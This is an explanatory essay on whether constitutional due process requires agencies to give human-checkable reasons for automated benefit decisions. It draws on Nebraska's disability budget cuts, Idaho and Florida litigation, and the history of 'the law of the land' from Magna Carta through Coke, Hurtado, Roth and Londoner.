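# Due process and automated decisions: does "the law of the land" require reasons a human can review?

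## The question and the argument behind it

Due process of law is the principle that a government may take away a person's life, liberty or property only by lawful and fair means. It descends from Magna Carta, the charter that King John of England granted in 1215. Under the charter, the Crown could imprison or dispossess a free man only by the judgment of his equals or "by the law of the land". An English statute of 1354 used the words "due process of the law" instead, and the United States Constitution later adopted nearly the same phrase. In the twentieth century, American courts applied the principle to welfare offices. Government agencies now leave some decisions to software, and lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether due process requires those agencies to give reasons that a human can check and overturn.

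Nicholas Bessey, a Nebraskan with a developmental disability, lives in the community rather than in an institution because Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people on low incomes, pays for his daily support. In September 2025 the state's Department of Health and Human Services wrote to his sister and guardian, Angela Bessey, about his budget for the coming year. The letter, which his lawyers quote in Legal Aid of Nebraska's *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026), said his annual budget would be "Intermediate" and added in a comment that his level "has been redetermined and has not changed". It gave no dollar amount, but the budget had dropped from about $194,000 to $126,437.19. His condition had not improved, according to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*,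 and he had received the higher level of care for 14 years.

The new figure came from interRAI, an assessment system that Nebraska adopted for its disability programmes in July 2025. According to the department's account, which the Nebraska Legislature (2026) published, the assessment results place each person in a "case-mix" group of people whose care should cost about the same. The group determines a funding tier, and the tier determines a budget. Nearly 600 people lost funding under the new tool, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*. The department replies that 717 more people have gained access to services since the tool came into use.

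Bessey got a hearing in January 2026, where he disputed several answers in the assessment, including those about his race, his medications and the help he needs with meals. The director of the state's disability division upheld the cut five days later. The director wrote that interRAI was more accurate than the old tool and that Bessey had not shown that changing any answer would affect his funding. Legal Aid replies that he had no way to show this, because neither the state's regulations nor its policy manual contains the method for turning answers into tiers. That is one side's account in a lawsuit, but the problem is not new. In 2011, Idaho sent disabled residents letters that gave a budget figure but did not explain the cut, according to the federal appeals ruling in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (9th Cir. 2015).

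### Four kinds of automated decision system

An automated decision system is software whose output decides, or in practice settles, what happens to a particular person. The term is deliberately wider than "artificial intelligence". Jim Dempsey, who has studied how people can contest such systems, said in a conversation published by Lawfare that he and his colleagues mostly wrote of "advanced automated systems", partly to avoid getting stuck on what counts as AI. What matters for due process is how the software gets from a person's file to a result, and there are four broad ways it can do this.

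With **a fixed rule in code**, officials choose the rule and programmers write it down, such as a rule that coverage ends if a household's income exceeds the limit for its size. Florida's lawyers told a court in their *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (2026) that the same mainframe system has determined Medicaid eligibility and generated the termination notices for 35 years. A rule like this always yields a ground for the result, which is the condition the person failed to meet, although the agency may not print it.

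**A fitted formula.** An analyst takes records of past cases and calculates the weights that best reproduce them, for instance how much the state spent on each person. The software then applies those weights to a new person:

budget = constant + (weight₁ × fact₁) + (weight₂ × fact₂) + … 

Each fact is a statement such as "needs assistance with toileting", and each weight is the dollar amount the formula attaches to it. For one woman in Idaho, the constant was $24,476.75. Her age subtracted $3,190.68 and her living situation added $8,881.87, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2012), and other entries raised or lowered the total. Anyone who has the table can check the arithmetic. It is harder to argue with a weight, because it came from fitting the formula to old data, and no official ever judged that a given need deserves that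 amount.

In a **machine-learned model**, a computer does the fitting on a much larger scale, often adjusting millions of internal numbers until the outputs match a set of examples. A single one of those numbers seldom represents anything a person would recognise as a ground for a decision. Face recognition usually works this way. Police arrested Francisco Arteaga for robbery after a face recognition system matched his image to surveillance footage, and he spent nearly four years in pre-trial detention while he fought for information about the system. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, discusses the case in Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026). He contrasts "black box" systems with interpretable models, in which a person can read the factors and weights. Some machine-learned models are interpretable, so knowing that a model is machine-learned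 isn't enough to tell whether anyone can check its result.

A **language model** is a machine-learned model trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. It can take in a whole case file and return a recommendation and an explanation in prose, but the explanation is also generated text and may not match how the recommendation arose. Some of the uses in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) are peripheral to the decision, such as chatbots that answer Medicaid questions and a New Hampshire project with Google's Gemini to streamline how people submit information for unemployment claims. Florida's lawmakers have gone further and budgeted for an AI system to check eligibility for food assistance, though it may not be a language model.

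Ranking these from transparent to opaque is only partly right, because an agency can keep a simple formula secret or rely on a vendor that does. Houston's school district, for example, rated its teachers with a private company's undisclosed method. An agency may also not understand its own tool. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over its home-care algorithm, told Axios that the state had nobody on staff who could explain the algorithm mechanically until more than a year and a half into using it.

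Nebraska's chart shows that people can catch errors when they have something to read. In September 2026, two mental health professionals, both parents of people in the programme, told a state committee that officials had made typing errors when copying interRAI's index of case-mix values. They said the errors could give one participant nearly $68,000 too much and another the same amount too little (Bamer, 2026, *Mental health professionals highlight errors in Nebraska assessment for developmentally disabled*). The department promised to look into it.

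### Where the guarantee sits, and what it contains

In the United States, the federal Constitution outranks ordinary legislation, and courts can block an agency's action if it conflicts with the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment, of 1791, forbids the federal government to deprive any person of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". The Fourteenth, of 1868, places the same prohibition on the states, which is why Bessey invokes it against Nebraska. Both amendments' due process clauses apply to government and those who act for it, not to private companies in general.

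"Property" covers more than land and money. It can include a tenured job or a benefit that a statute grants to anyone who meets its conditions. Lawyers call such a claim a protected interest, and its loss triggers the guarantee of due process. Bessey's petition asserts a protected interest in his disability services.

The guarantee has two branches. Procedural due process, which *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) defines as "the mechanics of fairness", governs the steps that officials must follow before they take something away. Substantive due process governs whether they may take it at all. Since the late nineteenth century, the Supreme Court has held that the government may not infringe some rights the Constitution does not list, including privacy, without an exceptionally strong justification, however careful its procedures. Whether Nebraska may spend less on Bessey is a separate question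 from whether it told him why and listened to his answer. The argument about reasons concerns the second question, which is procedural.

Three procedures recur in it:

- **Notice** is a message that tells a person what the government intends to do and on what grounds, in time for the person to respond.
- A **hearing** is the occasion for that response, where the person can offer evidence and dispute the government's before a decision-maker with no stake in the result. It may be a full trial or a short session with an agency official.
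- An **appeal** asks a higher authority, often a court, to correct the decision. Filing one can also hold matters in place. By Nebraska statute, a petition like Bessey's suspends the director's order while the court considers it.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 case about New York City's welfare payments, the Supreme Court required a hearing "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) interprets this to include a genuine chance to contest the evidence behind the decision. A person who does not know the grounds for a decision can attend the hearing but has nothing to contest.

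### Reviewable, reviewed, or made by a human

People who ask for "a human in the loop" may want any of three things, and an agency can provide one without the others.

A decision is *reviewable* by a human if someone with power to change the result can follow the reasons for it, check them against the record and reject them, whether or not anyone does. For example, if Florida's mainframe printed the income it had used, the limit it had applied and the source of both figures, its decisions would be reviewable even though no official had looked at most of them.

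A decision has been *reviewed* once a person has looked at it. Nebraska's department told Bamer that every assessment that lowers a funding tier automatically gets a second review, and Bessey also had a hearing. His lawyers say his case was reviewed but not reviewable, because neither he nor anyone outside the department could trace an answer on the form to a sum of money. Review can also fall short because the reviewer lacks authority. Idaho's hearing officers could uphold a budget or send it back for recalculation, but could not change it.

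A decision is *made* by a human when a person, rather than software, chooses the outcome. That does not guarantee either of the other two things. A caseworker who cuts a benefit on a hunch and writes nothing down has made a human decision that no one can check. There is also a wide middle ground, in which software recommends an outcome and an official signs it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on AI in American government, discusses AI that helps human adjudicators separately from the more ambitious plan of moving adjudication into a few specialised AI systems.

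European law shows how much wording matters. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its special protections may not apply when a human takes part. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) compares this with Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, which entitles people to learn the reasoning behind data processing when its results are applied to them. The treaty's wording comes closer to requiring that decisions be reviewable than the GDPR's, which depends on whether a human took part.

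### The argument in numbered steps

The case for a constitutional right to reasons that a human can check runs as follows.

1. "The law of the land" in Magna Carta means due process of law.
2. Due process of law means fair procedure, and not only that officials had legal authority for what they did.
3. Fair procedure requires reasons, in the sense of the grounds for the decision in this person's case. A general description of the system is not enough.
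4. Those reasons must be ones that a human with power to change the result can follow, check against the record and reject.
5. So a government may not let an AI system decide a person's case if the system cannot supply such reasons.

The later steps have committed defenders. In *Position*, a machine learning conference paper, Rane (2025) argues that American due process already includes the right to understand the reasons for certain major decisions and to contest them. Garrett came close to step 5 when he told Duke Law, "A black box system offers no notice."

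Each step is disputed. Some legal historians doubt step 1 because "due process" in a medieval statute may have meant little more than the correct writ or summons. Some judges dispute step 2 because they think the phrase requires only that government follow the law as it stands, as Justice Hugo Black argued on the US Supreme Court.

State agencies are the usual opponents of step 3. In the Medicaid lawsuit over its notices, Florida argued that it does enough by telling people that coverage is ending, giving "a reason why" and informing them of their right to a hearing, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order on Motion to Stay* (2026). The state also argued that it need not include individual facts because the public is presumed to know the law and can call for details, according to the opposing lawyers' summary in the Florida Health Justice Project's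 *Chianne D. Fact Sheet* (2026). A federal appeals court ruled against Florida in November 2026 and left in place an order for individualized notices, according to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*.

Some scholars doubt step 4 because they think testing a system across thousands of cases protects people better than having a human read one file at a time. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* takes roughly this position, arguing that human review "has deep problems" and that a centralised AI adjudicator could be evaluated and corrected more rigorously than a staff of human ones.

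Agencies that keep an official at the end of the process tend to accept all of this but resist step 5. They argue that the software only advises, and that the official can supply the reasons even if the software cannot. The strength of this argument depends on whether the official could have reached or rejected the result without the software's output.

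## How "the law of the land" came to mean "due process of law"

History supports step 1 of the argument better than step 2. English lawyers were treating "the law of the land" and "due process of law" as equivalents by the seventeenth century, and the US Supreme Court followed them, so step 1 is reasonably secure. Step 2 is harder to support because a king who jails someone under a valid statute, in the way it prescribes, has arguably respected the law of the land, however unfair the statute is. The idea that the phrase also demands *fair* procedure owes more to nineteenth-century American judges than to Magna Carta.

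### Chapter 39, phrase by phrase

In chapter 39 of the 1215 Magna Carta, King John gave up the power to detain and punish people at will, as the Heritage Foundation explains. Later issues of the charter are shorter, so the same five-part promise is chapter 29 in the 1225 version and in the one that entered the statute book in 1297.

- *No free man.* Many English people in 1215 were unfree tenants, and the promise did not cover them. William Sharp McKechnie, who wrote a commentary on the charter in 1905, thought "free man" might even mean only owners of freehold land, though he considered the question open.
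- *Shall be seized, imprisoned, dispossessed, outlawed, exiled or in any way destroyed.* The list runs from arrest to the loss of land to the loss of all legal protection, which is what outlawry meant. The last item is a catch-all.
- *Nor will we go against him or send others against him.* The king promised not to use force himself or through his men. Lawyers later took these words to refer to trials at the king's suit.
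- *Except by the lawful judgment of his peers.* Peers were the man's social equals, and not yet a jury.
- *Or by the law of the land* (in Latin, *vel per legem terrae*). Chapman and McConnell (2012), in *Due Process as Separation of Powers*, take this to mean the "standing law that governed all of the King's subjects in England", in a passage that Stanford Law School reproduces. On that view the opposite of the law of the land is a command aimed at one man.

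Nothing here mentions notice, a hearing or reasons. The first lawful route at least involves a judgment, but the charter does not describe what the second involves, so everyone who has relied on it since has had to decide what it requires.

### The statute of 1354

Parliament made the first important attempt to restate "the law of the land" in a statute of 1354, under Edward III. It provided that no man "of what Estate or Condition that he be" should lose his land, his liberty, his inheritance or his life "without being brought in Answer by due Process of the Law". The original is in the French that English lawyers then used, and the phrase is *par due proces de lei*. The new wording protected everyone, whereas John's promise had protected free men. It also replaced the reference to a body of rules with a procedure, requiring that somebody bring the person to answer.

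An act from about three years earlier shows what Parliament was worried about. People were making private accusations to the king or his council, and the council was having the accused arrested. Parliament forbade this unless local people had first made a formal accusation, called an indictment or presentment, or someone had obtained an "original writ", the royal order that opened a lawsuit. "Process" here looks like a narrow technical word for the documents that bring a person before a court. The political scientist Keith Jurow came to that conclusion in 1975, and it is the main reason to doubt that the medieval phrase had anything to do with fair procedure in general.

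The narrow sense is still somewhat useful to people who want a government to give reasons. A man "brought in answer" learned from the indictment or writ who was complaining and of what, so he had something to answer. This notice was much less than a statement of why he lost, and it came before any decision.

For two centuries after Edward III, lawyers made little use of the chapter. A barrister named Robert Snagge revived it in 1581, and by the end of that decade others were citing it in many kinds of case. In 1628 Parliament used it against Charles I. The Petition of Right used both "the law of the land" and "due process of law" to describe the only lawful way to imprison a free man, and it ruled out detention at the king's special command "without any charge", according to the encyclopedia entry *Law of the Land*. Of the English documents in this tradition, the Petition comes closest to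 demanding grounds, because it was directed at a king who imprisoned people without giving any.

### Coke's two definitions

Edward Coke established for later lawyers that "the law of the land" meant "due process of law." He was a barrister and then a judge from 1606 until the king dismissed him in 1616. He equated the two phrases in the second part of his *Institutes*, a commentary on old statutes. Modern writers date this book to 1606, 1608, 1641 or 1642. The best date is 1642, which appears on the title page of the first edition, published eight years after Coke died. The 1606 date may come from the year he became a judge.

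Coke divided chapter 29 into nine "branches", and in the first two he explained the law of the land in two ways. In the text from Liberty Fund's *Sir Edward Coke explains one of the key sections of Magna Carta*, he first calls it "the Common Law, Statute Law, or Custome of England", which is a list of the sources of law. A few lines later he calls it "the due course, and processe of Law", which concerns how officials must proceed. Coke evidently saw no tension between them, since English law in his day consisted largely of procedures, but a reader can quote the first to emphasize statutes or the second to emphasize hearings. Most later disagreement about the phrase goes back to the choice between the two explanations.

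In his commentary on Magna Carta, Edward Coke cited a statute of 1363 in which, he wrote, "due process of law" replaced the charter's phrase "the law of the land". He then listed indictment by "good and lawfull men" or an original writ. American judges later argued for decades over whether these were examples of due process or its definition.

Jurow argued in 1975 that Coke was trying to show that only the common law, the law that judges had built up case by case, was the law of the land. Another scholar, Robert Riggs, replied in 1990 that this was "manifestly wrong", because Coke expressly named statute and custom as well. Riggs is plainly right about the words of the first branch. Jurow's view has some support, though, because Coke wrote "due proces of the common law" where the 1354 act has "due Process of the Law", and he spent much of his career defending the common-law courts against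 rivals that answered to the Crown. Coke may have wanted his readers to think mainly of the common law, but he did not define "the law of the land" that way.

If statutes are part of the law of the land, a legislature can change it by passing a new statute, and an agency that follows that statute when it automates decisions has complied with the law of the land. Old court procedures would limit Parliament only under the narrower definition that Jurow attributed to Coke.

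Coke clearly excluded an official's bare order from the law. In the Case of Proclamations of 1610, he held that English law had three parts (common law, statute and custom) and that "the King's proclamation is none of them".

### Regina v. Paty and the supremacy of Parliament

In 1704 the Court of Queen's Bench had to apply the phrase to Parliament. The House of Commons had sent John Paty and several others to Newgate Prison because they had gone to court over their right to vote. The prisoners invoked chapter 29 of Magna Carta. Justice Littleton Powys answered that the law of the land "is not confined to the common law" and covers every other kind of law in force in the realm, including the law of Parliament. He read the 1354 statute as an explanation of Magna Carta and said the statute meant "that all commitments must be by a legal authority".

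Chief Justice John Holt dissented, but on ground that Powys would have recognised. He thought one house of Parliament, acting without the other, had no legal authority to jail these men. Neither judge's reading turned on whether the Commons had treated Paty fairly. (Queen Anne later ended the parliamentary session, which freed him.)

English law stayed close to Powys's view. Coke himself had written that Parliament's power was "transcendent and absolute" and that Magna Carta could not stop a later statute that contradicted it. So in England the phrase limited the king, his ministers and perhaps a single house of Parliament, but no court could use it against an Act of Parliament. A British lawyer looking for a right to reasons today would start instead with the judge-made rules called natural justice.

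### The phrase in American constitutions

After independence, all eight of the early state constitutions that included the guarantee used the older wording, "law of the land", according to *Law of the Land*. New York's legislature chose "due process of law" for its bill of rights in 1787, and *Commentary on the New York Bill of Rights, 1787* (Lincoln, 2018) traces that clause to chapter 39 and the act of 1354. The Fifth Amendment followed New York's wording four years later.

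Nobody knows quite why the Fifth Amendment says "due process of law" instead of "the law of the land." The amendment passed without any meaningful debate, according to the Heritage Foundation, and the legal scholar Ryan Williams concedes in *Substantive Due Process in Historical Context* (Cato Unbound, 2012) that there is little evidence about the choice of words. He thinks the most plausible original meaning is a requirement of "fair and impartial judicial procedures" like those of the common law.

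The Supreme Court explained why the Fifth Amendment says "due process of law" instead of "the law of the land" in its first full discussion of the clause, *Den Ex Dem. Murray v. Hoboken Land & Improvement Co*, which lawyers call *Murray's Lessee*. The Library of Congress places the case in the December 1855 term, though it is usually cited to 1856. Relying on Coke, Justice Benjamin Curtis wrote that the framers had "undoubtedly" meant the newer phrase as an equivalent of Magna Carta's older one. He reasoned that the framers had already guaranteed jury trial in separate clauses, so repeating "the judgment of his peers" would have been redundant, while using "the law of the land" without that phrase might have raised doubts. Curtis did not say what the doubts were, but Article VI calls the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land". If the Fifth Amendment had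 used the same phrase, the government could have argued that any federal statute satisfied it.

Samuel Swartwout had been collector of customs at the port of New York. In November 1838, Treasury auditors found that he owed $1,374,119 on his account. The Treasury's solicitor then issued a "distress warrant" under an 1820 statute, and a federal marshal sold Swartwout's land. No judge took part. Other people claimed the same land through an ordinary court judgment against him, and they argued that the government had taken it without due process of law.

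Curtis wrote that the clause restrains Congress as well as the president and the courts, so Congress cannot make any procedure it likes into due process "by its mere will". He then set out a two-stage test. A court should first check whether the procedure conflicts with another part of the Constitution. If it does not, the court should look to the "settled usages and modes of proceeding" of English law before the colonists left, provided that Americans had gone on using them.

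The Court upheld the warrant against Swartwout because the Crown had always had quick and harsh ways to recover money from its own revenue officers. Auditors fixed the sum, an inquiry followed without notice, and then property was seized. Massachusetts had a similar law in 1786, and so did several other states. Curtis wrote that due process "generally" includes regular allegations, a chance to answer and a trial, but not always. So the Court claimed the power to strike down a procedure that Congress had enacted, and upheld one that gave the debtor no hearing before he lost his land, though the 1820 act let him take the account to court afterwards.

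According to Georgetown Law's summary, Eberle (1987) found that judges in early American cases usually used the first stage of Curtis's test, looking for a more specific constitutional protection before turning to due process.

### A fourteen-dollar ring and a murder in Sacramento

The next dispute was about Coke's examples. In *Jones v. Robbins* (1857), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court considered the case of a man who had pleaded guilty in a Boston police court to stealing a fourteen-dollar gold ring from a shop and had received six months' hard labour. A state law of 1855 let police courts try thefts of up to fifty dollars and send thieves to the state prison without a grand jury (the panel of citizens that decides whether to issue an indictment).

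The Massachusetts constitution used Magna Carta's wording. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw wrote that "the law of the land" could not mean the law in force at the time of the trial, because the legislature could change that law at will and the guarantee would then be "wholly nugatory and void". This remains the best short argument against Powys's reading in a country with a written constitution. Shaw took a fixed meaning from Coke instead, holding that due process required indictment by a grand jury, at least for crimes that carried the disgrace of state prison. The police court's power to try such crimes without an indictment was therefore void.

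Justice Pliny Merrick disagreed. He pointed out that Coke had added "or by writ original" immediately after mentioning indictment, so Coke was giving examples of due process and had not limited it to indictment. Merrick took the guarantee to be a trial in court under a general law that applies to everyone.

The U.S. Supreme Court took Merrick's side 27 years later, in *Hurtado v. People of State of California* (1884). California's constitution let a district attorney charge someone with a serious crime by "information", a written accusation of his own, once a magistrate had examined the evidence. In 1882 the district attorney of Sacramento County charged Joseph Hurtado with murder this way. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to death. Hurtado argued that the Fourteenth Amendment entitled him to a grand jury, but the Court ruled against him by seven votes to one.

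Justice Stanley Matthews had to get past both Coke and *Murray's Lessee*. On Coke, he wrote that indictment was only "an example and illustration" of due process. If it were essential every time the Crown jailed someone, then prosecuting minor offences by information would have been illegal too, and English judges had rejected that argument long before. Coke was also discussing prosecutions by the Crown. A murder victim's family could bring a private prosecution, called an appeal, with no grand jury, and someone tried it as late as 1817. (The case collapsed when the accuser refused to fight the defendant in trial by battle.)

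Curtis had held in *Murray's Lessee* that a procedure with a long history counts as due process. Matthews pointed out that this does not mean a procedure without one fails, a distinction that matters a good deal for new technology. To insist on old forms, he wrote, "would be to deny every quality of the law but its age". He added that the old forms did not deserve such reverence. Under the twelfth-century rules that gave England the grand jury, an accused man faced ordeal by water and might have to leave the country even if he passed.

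He also argued from the text. The Fifth Amendment guarantees a grand jury in one clause and due process in another, and a reader should assume that neither clause is redundant. Due process therefore does not by itself include a grand jury, and the same words in the Fourteenth Amendment do not include one either.

Matthews's account of what due process includes is the origin of step 2 in its modern form. He wrote that these maxims guarded only against the executive in England, but in America had become "bulwarks also against arbitrary legislation". States may devise new procedures within the limits of "those fundamental principles of liberty and justice" on which American institutions rest. He borrowed Daniel Webster's description of law as something "which hears before it condemns, which proceeds upon inquiry". Acts that punish a named person or transfer one citizen's property to another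 are not law in this sense, even if a legislature passes them. California's procedure met the standard because a magistrate had tested the evidence, the accused had a lawyer and could cross-examine witnesses, and a full jury trial followed.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting in *Hurtado v. California*, used Curtis's own test against the majority. He cited Blackstone, the standard authority on English law, and several others to show that nobody in England could face a capital charge by information. If settled usage is the test, California's procedure failed it. Harlan also attacked Matthews's argument from superfluous words. The Bill of Rights separately lists the rights against self-incrimination, to confront witnesses and to a jury, so on Matthews's logic due process would include none of them, and a state could try a man for his life before a single justice of the peace.

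Harlan had the better history for murder cases, but the majority read Coke's sentence more accurately, since Coke did name the writ alongside the indictment. Leonard Levy, in an entry on *Hurtado v. California*, calls the case a watershed and agrees with Harlan that Coke explicitly associated due process with grand juries. According to Levy, due process had for centuries meant a set of particular procedures, mostly connected with jury trial. After *Hurtado* it meant a general principle whose contents judges had to work out. This left states freer to drop old protections, but it also let people ask for protections unknown to English courts, such as a right to reasons for an automated decision.

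### What the words meant in 1791

Originalists, who think the Constitution keeps the meaning it had when Americans adopted it, have reopened the question, and some reject step 1 as well as step 2. In *The Original Meaning of "Due Process of Law" in the Fifth Amendment*, Crema and Solum (2022) argue that lawyers in 1791 distinguished three phrases. "The law of the land" meant all the law in force. "Due course of law" meant the whole of a legal proceeding, including trials and appeals. "Due process of law" meant only the formal documents, usually from a court, that summon a person or authorise an arrest or seizure. They write that the clause therefore does not require procedures to be fair. On this account, Curtis was wrong to equate "due process of law" with "the law of the land", and almost every modern decision under the Fifth Amendment is either wrong or wrongly reasoned.

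Crema and Solum's theory would help an agency less than that sentence suggests. They also conclude that the executive must get a court's approval before it takes away life, liberty or property. A federal agency that cut off someone's protected property by letter, without that approval, would violate this requirement whether or not it gave reasons. The agency would probably argue that a public benefit was not "property" in 1791, but that is a separate argument. The theory also covers only the Fifth Amendment. Crema and Solum leave open whether the meaning of "due process of law" had changed by 1868, when the Fourteenth Amendment applied the phrase to the states. The Supreme Court had decided *Murray's Lessee* twelve years earlier, so a lawyer drafting in 1868 had good reason to think "due process of law" and "the law of the land" were equivalent.

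Other scholars find more in the clause. Chapman and McConnell read it as a separation-of-powers rule that requires a court to apply general law before the government takes anything from an individual. Randy Barnett and Evan Bernick have presented evidence that it required a hearing before a neutral judge, at which a person could argue that the statute was not really law. Andrew Hyman has accused both of them, and Justice Neil Gorsuch, of misreading Coke, according to the Federalist Society's *Defending Substantive Due Process on Originalist Grounds*. By contrast, Lawson (2017), in *Take the Fifth... Please!*, concludes that the clause is basically irrelevant to the Constitution's original meaning.

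These scholars disagree too much about what "due process of law" meant in 1791 for that meaning to support a right to reasons. The older sense of "process" is strong evidence for the narrow view, but that view would overturn a large body of settled law, and the Supreme Court has not adopted it. An advocate of step 2 does better to rely on precedent, which has gone against the narrow view since the 1850s.

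### Three readings and one hard case

Apart from the narrow view of "process", there are three main historical answers to the question of when the government has deprived a person of something with due process of law.

- **Legal authority:** it has done so if, and only if, a law in force authorised the deprivation and officials followed the steps which that law prescribes. This was Powys's view. As Crema and Solum note, it was also close to the view of Justice Hugo Black, who wrote in 1967 that the phrase called for a trial under the law in effect at the time of the alleged offence.
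- **Settled customary procedure:** it has done so if officials used a procedure that English law had established before the colonists left and that Americans kept. Curtis treated this as sufficient. Harlan went further and treated it as necessary, so that a state could not drop a protection which the old law required. Crema and Solum attribute a related view to Justice Antonin Scalia, who looked to the law at the time of adoption.
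- **Fundamental fairness:** it has done so if, and only if, the procedure, old or new, respects the basic principles of a fair decision, whatever the statute provides. This is the reading that grew out of *Hurtado*.

Suppose a state legislature orders its disability agency to set each participant's yearly budget at whatever figure a named AI model returns. The legislature passed the statute properly, and the statute breaches no other part of the Constitution. No one, including the agency, can explain how the model turns a person's file into a figure. The agency feeds in accurate files, runs the model and mails the results. One participant, who has a protected interest in her support, receives a letter telling her that her budget has been cut by a third.

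On the legal-authority reading she has no case, because a law in force ordered the cut and the agency followed it. She could object if the agency had run the wrong model or used someone else's file, because it would then have departed from the statute. She could also object if the agency had adopted the model without any legal authority, for the reason Coke gave about royal proclamations. That would protect people in some disputes, since agencies sometimes adopt software without clear authority. It gives no protection against a clear statute, and Shaw would have objected that a guarantee means little if any new statute can satisfy it.

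The settled-procedure reading gives no direct answer, because English law before the colonists left had nothing like the model. The answer depends on which old procedure the model resembles. The agency's lawyer would point to Swartwout's case, in which officials calculated a sum and took the property without a prior hearing, and the Court upheld it. Her lawyer would reply that the auditors worked from an account that Swartwout, and later a court, could check entry by entry, whereas she has only a total. Her lawyer could add that Swartwout was a public officer who had handled the government's money. Her lawyer might prefer the analogy of the indictment or the writ, which at least gave the complaint to the person who had to answer it. The agency could respond that those documents opened lawsuits and did not explain official decisions.

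I don't think we can use history to choose between these analogies, because the two sides disagree about the features that would make one of them apt.

Only the fundamental-fairness reading lets a court look past the statute and judge the procedure itself, so only it could forbid the scheme directly. Her lawyer would start with Webster's line about a law that hears before it condemns. *Hurtado* also contains a more useful passage. There the U.S. Supreme Court recalled an earlier case, *Kennard v. Louisiana*, and approved a procedure for, among other things, "notifying him of the case he is required to meet". A woman who has received only a figure does not know what case she has to meet, so she cannot show that the model got her needs wrong, even if she can prove that they are the same as last year.

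The agency could still point out that in *Kennard* the Court listed features that made a procedure good enough, but did not hold that a procedure fails if one is missing, and that *Hurtado* itself let a state abandon a centuries-old protection. She would reply that Hurtado lost only a preliminary step and still had a full trial ahead of him, while the model's figure is the decision. A judge who takes the fairness reading must therefore decide how much procedure this loss calls for, and American courts have done that since 1976 with the balancing test of *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

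## How much process is due when software decides

Courts that read due process as a demand for fairness apply it only when a person stands to lose liberty or property, and much of what governments give out counts as neither. It also matters whether officials judged the person individually or made a rule for everyone, and software tends to mix the two. A court settles these points before it weighs how much procedure the loss calls for.

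### Entitlements and favours

In 1968 Wisconsin State University in Oshkosh hired David Roth to teach political science for one academic year. The following winter its president told him that the university would not rehire him. The president gave no reason, because university rules did not require one. Roth had publicly criticised the administration for suspending 94 black students, and he suspected retaliation. A federal trial court ordered the university to give him reasons and a hearing, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed that order by five votes to three in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972).

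Justice Potter Stewart accepted that the job mattered to Roth, but wrote that when deciding whether due process applies, a court looks to the nature of an interest and not its weight. A property interest in a benefit requires "a legitimate claim of entitlement to it", and that claim must come from a source outside the Constitution, such as a state statute. Wisconsin gave teachers permanent posts after four years and let universities dismiss them only for cause. It promised a first-year teacher nothing beyond June 30 and set no standards for rehiring. A hearing lets someone prove that she meets the conditions for a benefit, so a discretionary benefit with no conditions, like Roth's rehiring, carries no right to one.

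The same logic applies when software awards a discretionary benefit. If a statute lets an arts agency give grants to anyone it likes, and the agency has a model pick the winners, a rejected artist has no due process right to an explanation. Disability support like Nicholas Bessey's is different if, as his petition asserts, the law gives him a protected interest in it. An agency that uses a fixed formula treats identical files identically, but that is a weak reason to call the benefit an entitlement while the formula is secret. Stewart linked property to "claims upon which people rely in their daily lives", and applicants cannot rely on a formula they have never seen.

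A person without an entitlement may still have a liberty claim. Stewart wrote that Roth would have had a right to answer if the university had accused him of dishonesty or barred him from other state university jobs. This reasoning could help people whom software labels as frauds, but in 1976 the Court held that damage to reputation is not enough unless the person also loses something else.

Once a statute has created an entitlement, the legislature cannot also decide how little procedure protects it. James Loudermill was a security guard for Cleveland's school board, and Ohio law let the board dismiss him only for cause. The same statute set the steps for dismissal, and the trial court reasoned that because the board had followed them, Loudermill had by definition received all the process he was due. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), holding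 that before dismissal a tenured employee must have notice of the charges, an explanation of the employer's evidence and a chance to give his side. This rules out the legal-authority reading under current law. A legislature could abolish a disability benefit altogether, but if it keeps the benefit and orders the agency to follow an AI model, judges decide whether that procedure is good enough.

### General rules and individual judgments

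Around 1900 Denver paved Eighth Avenue and divided the cost among the adjoining lots. Wolfe Londoner and other owners filed written objections, including that the charges exceeded the benefit to their land. The city council met without telling them, wrongly recorded that nobody had objected to how officials had divided the cost, and confirmed the charges. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court held the charges void. The owners had a right to support their objections "by argument however brief" and by proof "however informal", so letting them file written objections was not enough.

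State officials later raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent, again without a hearing, and this time the owners lost. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had dissented in Londoner's case, wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915). He conceded that the increase might be unjust to owners whose property officials had already valued in full. But he reasoned that legislatures pass general laws that hurt people, "sometimes to the point of ruin", without hearing each of them, and that those people are protected by their power over the lawmakers. Holmes distinguished the paving case because it concerned a small number of people, each affected "upon individual grounds".

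The weights in a budget formula resemble Denver's 40 per cent increase, because the same weight for a given need applies to everyone in the programme, but the formula's output resembles a paving charge, because it depends on what an assessor wrote about one person. On these precedents, a woman whose budget falls has a right to dispute whether she needs help with toileting, but she probably has no constitutional right to an individual hearing on how many dollars that need should add.

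Holmes's reasoning works best when an agency has adopted its formula openly. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court let the Social Security Administration use a published table to decide whether jobs existed for people of a given age, education and work experience, but each claimant still got a hearing on her own abilities. The reasoning works much less well for a rule nobody knows about. The law professor Danielle Citron gives an example in *Technological Due Process* (2008), based on Colorado's automated benefits system.

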